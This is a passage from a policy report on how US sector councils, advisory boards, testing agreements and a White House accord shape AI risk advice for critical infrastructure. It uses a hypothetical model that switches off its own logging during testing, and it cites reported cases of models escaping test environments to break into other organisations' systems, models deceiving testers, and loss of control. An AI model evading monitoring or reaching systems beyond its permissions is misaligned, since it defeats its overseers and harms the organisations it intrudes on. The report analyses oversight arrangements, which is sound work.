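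The public record contains almost no evidence of whether the councils changed a decision. To establish that, a researcher would need the council's submission, the agency's draft before it received the submission, the final text and preferably an official's explanation of the changes. A freedom-of-information request might produce some of these. Even if the energy assessment had repeated the utility's recommendation word for word, the department might have taken the idea from NIST or another company.

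Council influence is easier to trace in binding rules, because an agency that proposes one must normally publish it, invite comments and answer the significant ones in public. Agencies don't have to explain risk assessments or voluntary guidelines this way. This is why one of the clearer signs of council influence comes from outside AI policy, in CISA's draft regulation on reporting cyberattacks, which drew on the sectors' plans to decide which companies to cover.

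### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. This ended the requirement for annual assessments. It also removed the need for the better guidance that DHS had aimed to have ten weeks later. Companies could keep using the April 2024 guidelines, which had always been voluntary, but DHS no longer had yearly assessments on which to base updates.

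Other parts of the route closed in March 2025, when DHS ended CIPAC and a new executive order put NSM-22 under review. The order also called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days (Friedman, 2025, *Trump issues executive order on risk management*). The White House published the strategy in June 2026, about a year late. In July, sector risk assessments were still on hold pending the policy review.

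The 2021 statute still makes SRMAs responsible for assessing risks to their sectors, and it allows them to include AI. But it sets no annual deadline for assessing AI risks, and nearly all the agencies were working under such a deadline when they asked their councils about AI in the same winter.

### What does the job at the end of 2026

Several newer arrangements cover parts of the old work, mainly those concerning cyberattacks. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and security. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order also provides for a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can volunteer to work with the government. Sidley's *Cyber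 Strategy at the AI Frontier* (2026) quotes the clearinghouse's tasks, which are to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches.

In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, which the same order established to coordinate work on vulnerabilities across infrastructure sectors. Companies take part directly, so a bank or a utility can report a flaw sooner, without waiting for its council to agree on a text. Gold Eagle would help the electricity company if an intruder could exploit its AI tool. If the tool has only misread some new sensors, there may be no vulnerability to patch, and the Energy Department could not learn from a list of software flaws how many other utilities let AI send commands to their equipment.

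A White House task force on AI has also taken up cybersecurity, with little visible involvement from CISA. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as "nowhere to be seen". A month later, experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency may be contributing out of public view. But the councils' formal advice now passes through its director, so if CISA has little say in the task force, the councils also have little say through that channel.

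CISA is also rebuilding after staff cuts and has given itself a year to review its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, October 2026). *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's November guidance to staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks. The guidance could help a council's warning reach those officials if staff recognise an AI failure as a major risk.

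Later that month the White House announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" that includes modernizing federal systems (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The announcement is a press release, which can signal the president's priorities but cannot by itself restore the duty to assess each sector's AI risks.

The case for such assessments has grown stronger since 2024. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on December 3, argues that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to manage its risks, and that few safeguards have emerged. Kolasky formerly ran the CISA office that later wrote the three risk categories. The paper compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating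 cyber threats that they have struggled with ever since. It also warns that as AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when something goes wrong. In the transformer example, the outcome depended on one operator who was watching.

Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to act before AI is so deeply built into these systems that changing course becomes too expensive. They contrast an AI failure at a bank, which might send a customer a needless fraud alert, with one at a utility, which might cut off power. This somewhat understates the risk at banks, whose AI could also block payments on a large scale, but it shows why a single national list of AI risks is a poor substitute for looking at each sector.

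Companies can also advise the government outside the councils. The OT Cyber Coalition, which works on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on November 17, 2026. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the cybersecurity field, and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. Officials can ignore these recommendations, just as they can ignore a council's, but they are public, so anyone can later compare them with what the government does.

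## What sector councils recommend about AI

Most of what sector coordinating councils have published about AI is advice to their own members, although the councils exist to advise the government. The health council has written guides for hospitals, and the finance council has written guides for banks. Of their main AI documents, only a finance paper on identity fraud consists of requests to policymakers. Councils can also make requests to officials in private meetings, so they probably want more from the government than their published documents show.

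### Health: guides for hospitals

The Health Sector Coordinating Council does its AI work through a cybersecurity working group of almost 500 organisations, which set up an AI task group with 115 member organisations in October 2024. The council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025) lists the five subjects the task group's members divided among themselves: staff education, cyber defense, governance, medical device design, and AI from outside suppliers. The task group planned to publish its guidance by the end of March 2026. The supplier guide came out on April 15 and the governance guide on June 1.

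The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) is for the people who buy and manage AI in health care organisations. Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals, and Samantha Jacques of the hospital group McLaren Health led the work on it. The other contributors came from hospitals, insurers, consultancies and device makers such as Philips and Boston Scientific.

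The guide covers an AI product from the first proposal to its retirement. Before talking to any supplier, a hospital should write down the problem it wants to solve and check whether something simpler than AI would do. The hospital then rates the product by the harm a failure could cause.

| Impact | What a failure could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No effect on patient care, and users easily spot the error | Email autocomplete, meeting scheduling |
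| Medium | Affect individual patients, but people review every output | Decision support where the clinician decides |
| High | Affect several patients or a whole department | Automated dosing recommendations, AI triage |
| Critical | Cause serious harm or death, or disrupt the whole organisation | AI control of ventilators, diagnosis without a doctor's review |

The rating helps determine how closely the hospital's committees must review the product. The hospital then questions the supplier and negotiates a contract. The guide's sample contract terms cover who owns the data, whether the supplier may train its AI on them, how it manages updates, and who is liable when something goes wrong. The later steps are testing, staff training, monitoring, incident planning and, eventually, removal.

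Under the guide, the hospital whose sepsis software started to miss cases after a change of record system would probably have rated the software as high impact, because its predictions influence treatment. The hospital would also have asked the supplier what data the model depends on. But the supplier's answers alone would not have revealed the fault, since the hospital caused it by changing its own records. The council tells hospitals to pay particular attention to updates and to checking how AI products are configured. In this case, a fresh test after the change would have mattered most.

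Gaudet and Jacques also led the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), with Bill Reid of Google. The guide covers who in a hospital should make decisions about AI. The board should define how much autonomy AI may have in clinical decisions before the board must be told. Clinicians must have real authority over AI decisions that affect care, "not merely advisory input".

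The guide uses "must" for baseline requirements, "should" for strong recommendations and "may" for optional extras. Adopting the guide is voluntary, so "must" applies only to hospitals that have decided to follow it.

The federal office that coordinates health information technology (ONC) helped publicise the governance guide by announcing it to organisations covered by the health privacy law, according to ASRS's *ONC Announces New AI-Cybersecurity Governance Framework for Healthcare*, a notice for retina specialists. The notice also lists ONC as a participant in the council's work, so its endorsement is weaker evidence of the council's influence than one from an agency outside the group would be. The announcement did not make any part of the guide a federal requirement.

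### Finance: shared tools and 20 requests

The finance council worked much more closely with its regulators. It formed the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group with the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee, its government counterpart. More than 100 financial institutions helped shape the group's risk framework, ExecutiveGov reported. ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) describes the six resources that came out in February and March:

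- The AI Lexicon defines common terms, so that a bank's lawyers, its engineers and its suppliers mean the same thing by them.
- The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework adapts NIST's voluntary AI framework to finance.
- The identity resource consists of two papers on attacks that use AI to impersonate people, one for financial institutions and one for policymakers.
- A paper on explainability suggests how firms can make the results of generative AI easier to understand and trust.
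- The "data nutrition label", written with PNC Financial Services, is a standard way to evaluate the quality of the data an AI system uses.
- A resource on AI-enhanced fraud covers staff awareness, technical controls and what to do after a deepfake attack.

The risk framework is the most practical of these for a bank's own use of AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it contains a questionnaire on the bank's stage of AI adoption, a matrix that links risks to controls, and guidance on implementing the controls. Most of the 2024 federal assessments did not link risks to controls. A bank testing a chatbot for drafting letters can start with fewer controls than one that lets AI approve loans.

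The Treasury published the lexicon and the framework on February 19 as its own contribution to President Trump's AI Action Plan. Officials said in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector* that the documents would help institutions adopt AI faster and manage its risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the project as showing that government and industry could work together on secure AI, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

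Neither document creates a legal obligation. But ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, predicts that both will become reference points in bank examinations, audits and contracts. An examiner could ask a bank why it departs from the framework, and a bank without a good answer might find it easier to follow it. Guidance that a council helped write can thus gain some of the force of a rule without going through public comment.

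The finance council makes its requests to government in *Recommendations for Policymakers: Mitigating AI-Powered Attacks Against Identity and Authentication*. The American Bankers Association and the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, chaired the work. It took 18 months, and more than 130 experts contributed to this paper and its companion for banks, according to Jeremy Grant and Zack Martin of the coalition in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks*. The companion describes ten kinds of attack. They fall into three groups, which Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen AI fraud threat mitigation guidance* lists as deepfake impersonation, invented identities, and attacks by AI agents acting for criminals.

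Grant and Martin give two reasons why banks cannot solve this alone. First, federal rules govern how banks check customers' identities, and banks hesitate to use newer methods until regulators confirm that they comply. Second, only federal, state and local agencies can issue authoritative proof of identity, most of which is still on paper or plastic.

The paper's 20 requests follow from this. Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026) groups them into four initiatives on proof of identity, logging in, international standards and public education.

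The council wants a Treasury-led task force on proof of identity, grants to help states modernise their identity systems, and wider use of mobile driver's licences. A criminal with a good deepfake can imitate a customer's face on a video call, but not the secret cryptographic key that a phone with a mobile licence uses to prove identity. Security would then depend mainly on how carefully the state issues the licence and what happens when someone loses a phone. The council also wants the Social Security Administration to open its number-checking service to more uses. The service now supports only some credit-related business, so a bank cannot use it for every new account.

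The council recommends that regulators push banks towards passkeys and security keys for logins, which a customer cannot be tricked into reading out over the phone. It also asks policymakers not to restrict the data analysis that banks use to spot fraud. That would help catch criminals, but it would also protect the banks' freedom to collect and analyse customer data, and customers may weigh those two effects differently from the council.

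The council wants American officials to work with the European Union and others on digital identity wallets that function across borders. Budget and staff shortages limit American participation in the standards bodies, where China is active. The council also wants the Treasury and CISA to run public campaigns on deepfakes and passkeys.

The paper's figures show that fraud is a serious problem, but they are less useful for measuring AI's part in it. Deepfake incidents in financial technology rose 700% from 2022 to 2023, but that percentage means little without the starting number. The paper also notes that 42% of banks' suspicious activity reports in 2021 involved stolen or faked identities. Today's generative AI tools were not yet widely used then, so this figure is better evidence that identity checks were already weak. It still supports most of the requests, because stronger checks would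 stop fraud whether or not the fraud involves AI.

The government's response has been fairly favourable. Grant and Martin say the Treasury "echoed" the requests in a report to Congress on crime involving digital assets. In it, the Treasury said it would issue guidance on using digital credentials to identify customers and explore grants with Congress. A House bill, H.R. 7270, would have the Treasury run a grant programme for identity security.

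It is hard to tell how much of this the council caused. The Treasury sponsored the oversight group, so its officials may have proposed some of these ideas themselves. The coalition had also wanted the guidance on digital credentials for its own reasons, and its staff have an interest in describing the report as a success. Still, a council request and a later federal commitment on the same specific point are both public, which is rare.

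### Information technology: trade associations do the talking

The information technology council does not appear to have published anything on AI comparable to the health and finance documents. The sector's clearest public comments come from trade associations, including the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which is easy to mistake for the coordinating council because of its name.

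In early 2026 ITI commented on NIST's draft guidance for managing cybersecurity risks from AI. It asked NIST to say more about AI agents and about AI that monitors and controls critical infrastructure, including "fail-safe behavior", according to Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks in CSF 2.0*. A fail-safe system does something harmless when it fails. For example, an electricity company's AI tool that received nonsensical sensor readings would stop issuing commands and alert an operator.

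That request for more safety guidance came from an association of technology companies, and it would have placed little burden on them because NIST's cybersecurity framework is voluntary. ITI's earlier comments, on President Biden's 2023 order, were more protective of suppliers. Potomac Officers Club's *ITI Responds to NIST's Call for Safe AI Development, Use Recommendations* reports that ITI wanted audits to be proportionate to the risk. ITI also asked NIST to consider what both the developers of generative AI and the companies that deploy it should do about transparency, since suppliers would naturally want their customers to do some of that work.

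### What the sectors agree on

The preference for voluntary frameworks is the easiest to find. The health guides and the finance framework are optional and draw on NIST's voluntary AI framework. A cross-sector study by the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, found the same preference. Clinton, its president, describes reports by heads of information security in defense, energy, health, finance and IT. The researchers used AI tools to find eight points that the reports from all five sectors shared, including a preference for incentives and risk-based rules over uniform mandates.

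The study is decent evidence of what industry wants, but not that voluntary measures work better, since its respondents would have had to comply with the mandates. The preference for voluntary measures also has limits. The security chiefs accepted that company boards should be accountable for AI and have to show evidence that their controls work, and the finance council wants regulators to push banks towards passkeys.

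The documents offer less support for the idea that councils mainly want consistent rules across regulators. The Treasury hopes the shared lexicon will make supervision more consistent, but the banks' more pressing complaint is that existing rules on identity checks are out of date or unclear. A bank that wants to accept mobile driver's licences needs its own regulator to confirm that they count, even if every other regulator already accepts them. The health council takes the variety of rules as given and shows hospitals how to map their AI controls to each set.

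The health and finance councils both help small operators, mostly by giving them simpler instructions. The health council suggests a minimum set of questions for small and rural hospitals to ask suppliers. Under its governance guide, a hospital with fewer than 200 beds can give AI oversight to an existing committee and a part-time coordinator, while one with more than 500 beds should have a dedicated AI committee. The finance council's paper for banks includes a maturity model with first steps for institutions with few resources.

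Simpler instructions are useful, but they do not fund the staff time needed to follow them. The supplier guide runs to more than 100 pages, and a rural hospital with no security specialist may struggle to find the parts it needs. The finance council requests grants for state governments' identity systems, which would benefit small banks only indirectly. Clinton's security chiefs said that smaller organisations in every sector "cannot carry this burden alone".

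Both councils also want people to stay in control of important decisions. The health council has a five-level scale of AI autonomy, which hospitals can use to decide how much supervision a system needs. In a 2024 paper on AI and cybersecurity, the finance council advised banks to keep skilled people who can interpret the results of AI security tools, ABA Banking Journal reported.

Neither position would ban autonomous AI. The health council puts AI control of a ventilator in its highest risk class, but a hospital could still approve it after enough scrutiny. Human review may also protect patients less than the ratings imply. A product counts as medium impact partly because clinicians check every output, but a clinician who has seen it be right several hundred times may check less carefully.

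Legal protection for sharing information is not among the common AI recommendations. Industry groups have asked Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law, but neither the finance paper's four initiatives nor the key recommendations of the health council's supplier guide include such protection. *Deepfakes, Deception, and the Next Phase of Digital Fraud*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's account of a panel that discussed the finance paper, does list limited information sharing among the disadvantages defenders face. The two documents probably leave out legal protection because companies already have a separate campaign for it, which covers all cyber threats.

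### Where buyers and suppliers disagree

Hospitals and banks mostly buy their AI, and they often know little about what is in it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants suppliers to tell hospitals about training data, possible biases and the other products a system depends on. In a press release, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), it complains that some AI risks, such as leaks of training data, "go unreported by vendors". According to the supplier guide, some vendors also offer one-sided contracts or refuse to sign the agreements that health privacy law requires.

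One remedy is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and software inside a product. The health council supports it for medical devices. Government guidance reported by CyberScoop also tells operators of industrial equipment to demand such lists from suppliers. If researchers find that someone has tampered with a widely used model, a hospital with these lists can check within minutes whether any of its products contain it, instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies.

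AFME, which represents banks and other firms in European financial markets, makes similar requests of suppliers. It asks them to disclose clearly when a product includes generative AI and not to bundle new AI features with unrelated updates. Otherwise, a bank that urgently needs a security fix may have to accept an AI feature it has not tested.

Software suppliers are more cautious. SIIA, an association of nearly 400 companies, supports transparency in principle and recommends model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits. But in comments to the European Union's AI Office, it warned that overly rigid requirements could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

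That warning has some merit as an objection to publishing everything. A full list of training data could show competitors how a company built its model, and a public description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It is a much weaker objection to telling a customer in confidence, which the health council's contract terms are meant to allow. But confidentiality doesn't resolve the argument about money. A supplier that has told a hospital about a weakness may find it harder to deny responsibility later, and a hospital that used the product despite knowing about the weakness may find it harder to blame the supplier.

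The health council's members include both hospitals and suppliers, and some of its wording reads like a compromise. It recommends that hospitals "strive for" transparency from suppliers, depending on how the product is used and how risky it is. The governance guide, which a Google executive helped lead, describes the security of AI tools as a responsibility that hospitals and suppliers share. These positions are reasonable, since a hospital doesn't need the training history of a low-risk tool such as email autocomplete, but they also leave suppliers plenty of room to refuse requests for information.

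Much then depends on bargaining power. A hospital group with dozens of sites can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a rural hospital buying one licence probably has to accept the supplier's standard contract, however good the council's sample wording is. A law requiring disclosure would help the small hospital most, but the supplier guide's key recommendations are all for health care organisations to carry out themselves. This proves little about what the council might support, since guidance for members is not the usual place to propose a law. But suppliers on the council would have good reason to object to one.

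### Two efforts outside the councils

The OT Cyber Coalition, whose members include companies that sell security for industrial equipment, addressed all 18 of its November 2026 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The recommendations cover basic cybersecurity, the use of AI to defend industrial systems, and the resilience of those systems. The coalition mainly argues that keeping physical services running should be a central aim of American AI security policy.

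This is closer to the health council's concern with keeping care going when systems fail than to the finance paper, in which the main harm is fraud. The recommendations on AI defenses could create business for some of the coalition's members, but they address a real problem, since attackers are using AI to find weaknesses in industrial equipment faster than operators can respond. Officials should still get a second opinion on which operators could use such defenses.

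In August 2026 more than 100 technology, cybersecurity and financial firms also asked governments, AI developers and security suppliers to give infrastructure operators more access to defensive AI, according to *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) by the cybersecurity research firm IANS. Security experts IANS consulted thought access would not be enough without trained staff and sound basic security.

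The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit research organisation, starts with the operators least able to use such tools. Joshua Corman, who works there on public safety, devised its 100-day project to help small and rural operators withstand AI-powered attacks. *IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint to Confront AI Cyber Disruption* (2026) describes five volunteer groups that examine the consequences of disruption, the role of equipment suppliers, practical guidance, unconventional remedies, and policy.

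The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) covers services that people need to stay alive and safe, such as water, electricity, medical care and emergency response. It criticises the advice policymakers usually get, saying that most of it comes from security suppliers and large companies whose main concern is keeping data confidential. A small water utility cares more about keeping the water running and clean.

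The organisers think these operators are unlikely to use AI-powered defenses. They suggest that a utility disconnect equipment it cannot protect, or hold a "Day Without Internet" drill to practise running the plant by hand. They also raise the idea of a government-style trade-in scheme for old equipment that nobody can patch any more. A utility with three employees could run the drill next month, but it might never have the staff to manage an AI security system. But disconnecting equipment also removes the remote monitoring that lets three people run the plant.

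This approach is a useful challenge to the councils' documents. The health council gives a small hospital fewer questions to ask about its AI, while the institute's organisers would first ask whether the hospital can still treat patients when its computers are down. The health council's governance guide does cover manual fallback procedures, but they are one part of a long guide and may be the part that matters most for the smallest hospitals.

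The project can't yet show whether its approach produces better policy. Its organisers scheduled the presentation of their findings and recommendations for December 9, 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026).

### What the documents leave out

The main recommendations of the health and finance councils do not cover licensing of AI models, limits on their development, or loss of control over AI, in which a system pursues unintended aims and its operators cannot stop or correct it. The councils treat frontier developers mainly as suppliers. The supplier guide mentions OpenAI and Anthropic as examples in a question about where a product's model was trained.

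The health council's advice on AI agents is the closest it comes to addressing loss of control. Its governance guide has a chapter on systems that can act on their own and a section on managing the digital identities they use. Following this advice could limit the damage if an agent misbehaved in a hospital's network, but it would do little about a model that deceived its developer during testing, before any hospital bought it.

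Scope explains most of this absence. In *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), the Health Sector Coordinating Council says its governance guide focuses on cybersecurity and leaves wider AI risks to other programmes. The guide covers clinical safety only where it overlaps with cybersecurity. Hospitals care a great deal about clinical safety, so the council can't have limited the guide just to avoid subjects its members find inconvenient.

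The Institute for Security and Technology is a useful comparison because it is not an industry group. Its project on small operators, such as water utilities and hospitals, also concentrates on attacks and disruption. Yet the institute runs a separate initiative on models that could improve themselves, and lists loss of control among its research topics. It takes those risks seriously but leaves them out of the project on small operators because the operators can do little about them.

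Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the silence on licensing. Licensing would apply to AI developers, while most hospitals and banks are their customers. It might raise prices or delay new products, but it could also save buyers some of the checking they now do themselves. Banks need licences to operate and are used to the idea. Commercial interest would matter more in the information technology sector, where some members build the models.

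Still, the councils choose their own scope, and some of their members' views go beyond it. Clinton reports that the security chiefs thought the risk lay mainly in how companies connect and supervise AI, and less in the model itself. They worried about fraud and impersonation, "not speculative future capabilities". They are well placed to judge current attacks on their networks, but officials should give less weight to their view of future frontier models.

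The councils also don't recommend binding rules on how hospitals and banks use AI, and their members' interests explain this better than a lack of knowledge does. The councils have already worked out good practice in some detail, and the health council marks which of its recommendations it considers essential. It could ask the government to make a few of those compulsory, perhaps with money for small hospitals, but its members would then have to pay for compliance and answer to inspectors.

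## Boards and agreements through which AI developers are heard

Frontier AI developers have mostly advised the federal government outside the sector councils. Some also sell software to infrastructure companies and join council work for that reason, as Google does in health care. But developers and officials have discussed what the models can do through an advisory board, a research consortium, agreements to test models, a signed pledge and, since October 2026, a White House task force.

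Developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models, so the choice of arrangement affects what the government finds out. Suppose a company testing an unreleased model notices that the model has switched off part of the logging that records its actions. No hospital or utility has bought the model, so no council will hear about the problem from a member. The government learns of it only if the company tells someone. The response then depends on who else takes part in the arrangement, what they publish and whether they can do more than advise.

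### The AI Safety and Security Board

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for a board to advise the secretary of homeland security, and DHS set it up in April 2024. The founding notice, the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), let the secretary appoint up to 35 members and dismiss them at any time. The secretary chaired the board but had no vote. DHS did not invite applications. The secretary exempted the board from FACA under section 871, the same power that supports the sector councils' meetings, but DHS still promised a balanced membership.

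Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas began with 22 members:

| Type of member | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Infrastructure and defense companies | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
| Government | 3 | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the president's science adviser |
| Civil society and research | 6 | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Brookings, Stanford University |

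The board was broader than a sector council, so the head of a civil rights organisation could challenge the head of OpenAI about a draft before it reached the secretary. Although the board was about infrastructure, it had few infrastructure operators, and no hospital, bank or water utility had a seat. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta even though it builds large models.

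The board's main purpose was to advise on how infrastructure companies use AI, which is a narrower remit than its name suggests. The notice also allowed it to consider "emergent risks", so the developer could have raised the logging problem there. But the developer would have had to describe the fault in front of its main competitors, and the board could only send the secretary a recommendation.

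In November 2024 DHS published the board's main work, a voluntary framework that divides responsibility for AI in infrastructure among five groups. Under the framework, cloud and computing providers should vet their suppliers and watch for suspicious activity. AI developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of those that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure. Operators should be open about how they use AI, monitor how well it works and share the results with developers and researchers. Civil society groups should take part in research and standards, and governments should support research and cooperate internationally.

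The framework's division of labour would have helped the hospital whose sepsis software began to miss patients, because without it the hospital and the supplier could each have assumed that the other was checking. Under the framework, the hospital monitors the software in use and the supplier learns the results. The framework was voluntary, however, and DHS had little time to persuade anyone to follow it.

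On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked Biden's order, the acting head of DHS ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. This left the board without members about nine months after it was created. Unlike the sector councils, the board depended for its existence on the secretary who appointed it.

### The consortium at NIST

NIST admitted far more organisations to its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, universities and civil society groups. To join, an organisation described the expertise, data or equipment it could contribute and signed a research agreement with NIST. Working groups addressed technical subjects such as measuring a model's capabilities and identifying AI-generated content.

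The consortium's members helped NIST develop methods, and agreeing on policy was not part of their role. They could, for example, have worked on a standard test for whether a model interferes with its own monitoring. But no company was likely to describe an unreleased model's faults to 200 other organisations, so the consortium would probably never have heard about the incident that made the test necessary.

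In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI made separate agreements to give NIST's AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include every frontier developer. A company could therefore be frank with the testers, but outsiders could not check whether it had acted on the test results.

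The new administration kept the institutions but changed their purpose. In March 2025 NIST sent consortium members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety and fairness from the skills NIST wanted and asked members to help reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Since then, the consortium has been much less prominent than CAISI's work with individual developers. OpenAI's policy proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists CAISI's tests of models before release among the existing foundations for federal oversight of frontier models, but does not list the consortium.

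### Testing under Executive Order 14409

The order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the security agencies a larger part in this testing. Officials had become alarmed in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find weaknesses in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

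The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text of the order. The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design a scheme that works roughly as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
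2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the national cyber director, CISA's director and others.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and security.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

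Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, who get the model ahead of the public, although news reports described the period as a review before public release. Early access could help infrastructure companies protect themselves. A bank, for example, could use the model to search its own software for weaknesses before criminals had anything comparable. Anthropic was already doing something similar independently with Mythos, which it had offered to a small group of technology companies, banks and others. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added 150 organisations to that group.

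Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing or approval requirement for new models. The government can therefore examine a model and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot use the scheme to stop the release.

The scheme also tests only for dangerous cyber capabilities. Officials could examine the model that switched off its logging if it were also a very good hacker, but they would not necessarily look for the behaviour that worried the company. A model that habitually deceived its testers but had modest hacking skills would fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, meaning how models themselves behave, towards security against outside threats.

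The same analysis lists several ways the testing could fall short even on cyber risks. Major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the problems. The order relied on existing budgets. It would also gather sensitive details about many companies' models inside federal systems, making those systems a more attractive target for spies.

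Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but was uneasy about how the NSA would choose models and how the government would choose trusted partners. He thought vague criteria could let an administration punish companies it was in conflict with. His concern had some basis, since Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Others have complained that officials and developers worked out the framework in private.

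Testing is also not entirely voluntary, because developers know that officials have stronger powers elsewhere. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled them. OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reported in July that both companies thought the government had overreacted. A developer might share a model early to avoid a surprise later, or hold back because the tests could give officials a reason to intervene.

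OpenAI's own proposal, also dated June 2, would go further than the order in some respects. Once CAISI has the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to be evaluated there before public release. The tests would cover biological and other weapons risks, loss of control, and AI systems that speed up AI development, as well as hacking. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

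But under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and could release it without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. The deadline is reasonable protection against an agency that delays a model for a year, but it would also let Congress make the testing ineffective by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. Because OpenAI published the proposal, outsiders can at least find these clauses and argue about them, which they cannot do with what a company tells officials in a meeting.

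### The White House accord

By September 2026, what frontier models had done in their developers' hands was a more immediate worry than what criminals might do with them. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

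Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models do not break into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
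- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, and the design addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of independent directors that received its own reports from the safety team would have been more likely to hear those warnings.

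However, all four layers are inside the company. Under the accord, an engineer's report about the disabled logging could reach the board of directors, which could order a fix without anyone in government learning about the problem. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text also allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress or an agency tries to do so, the six companies' standards would be the obvious starting point.

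Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the administration announced no way to enforce the accord. The requirements for outside assessment are broad. Trump called the agreement morally binding and praised the companies for policing themselves. He argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. This has some merit, but it better supports hiring inspectors with the right skills than having none, and the accord itself depends on capable outside evaluators.

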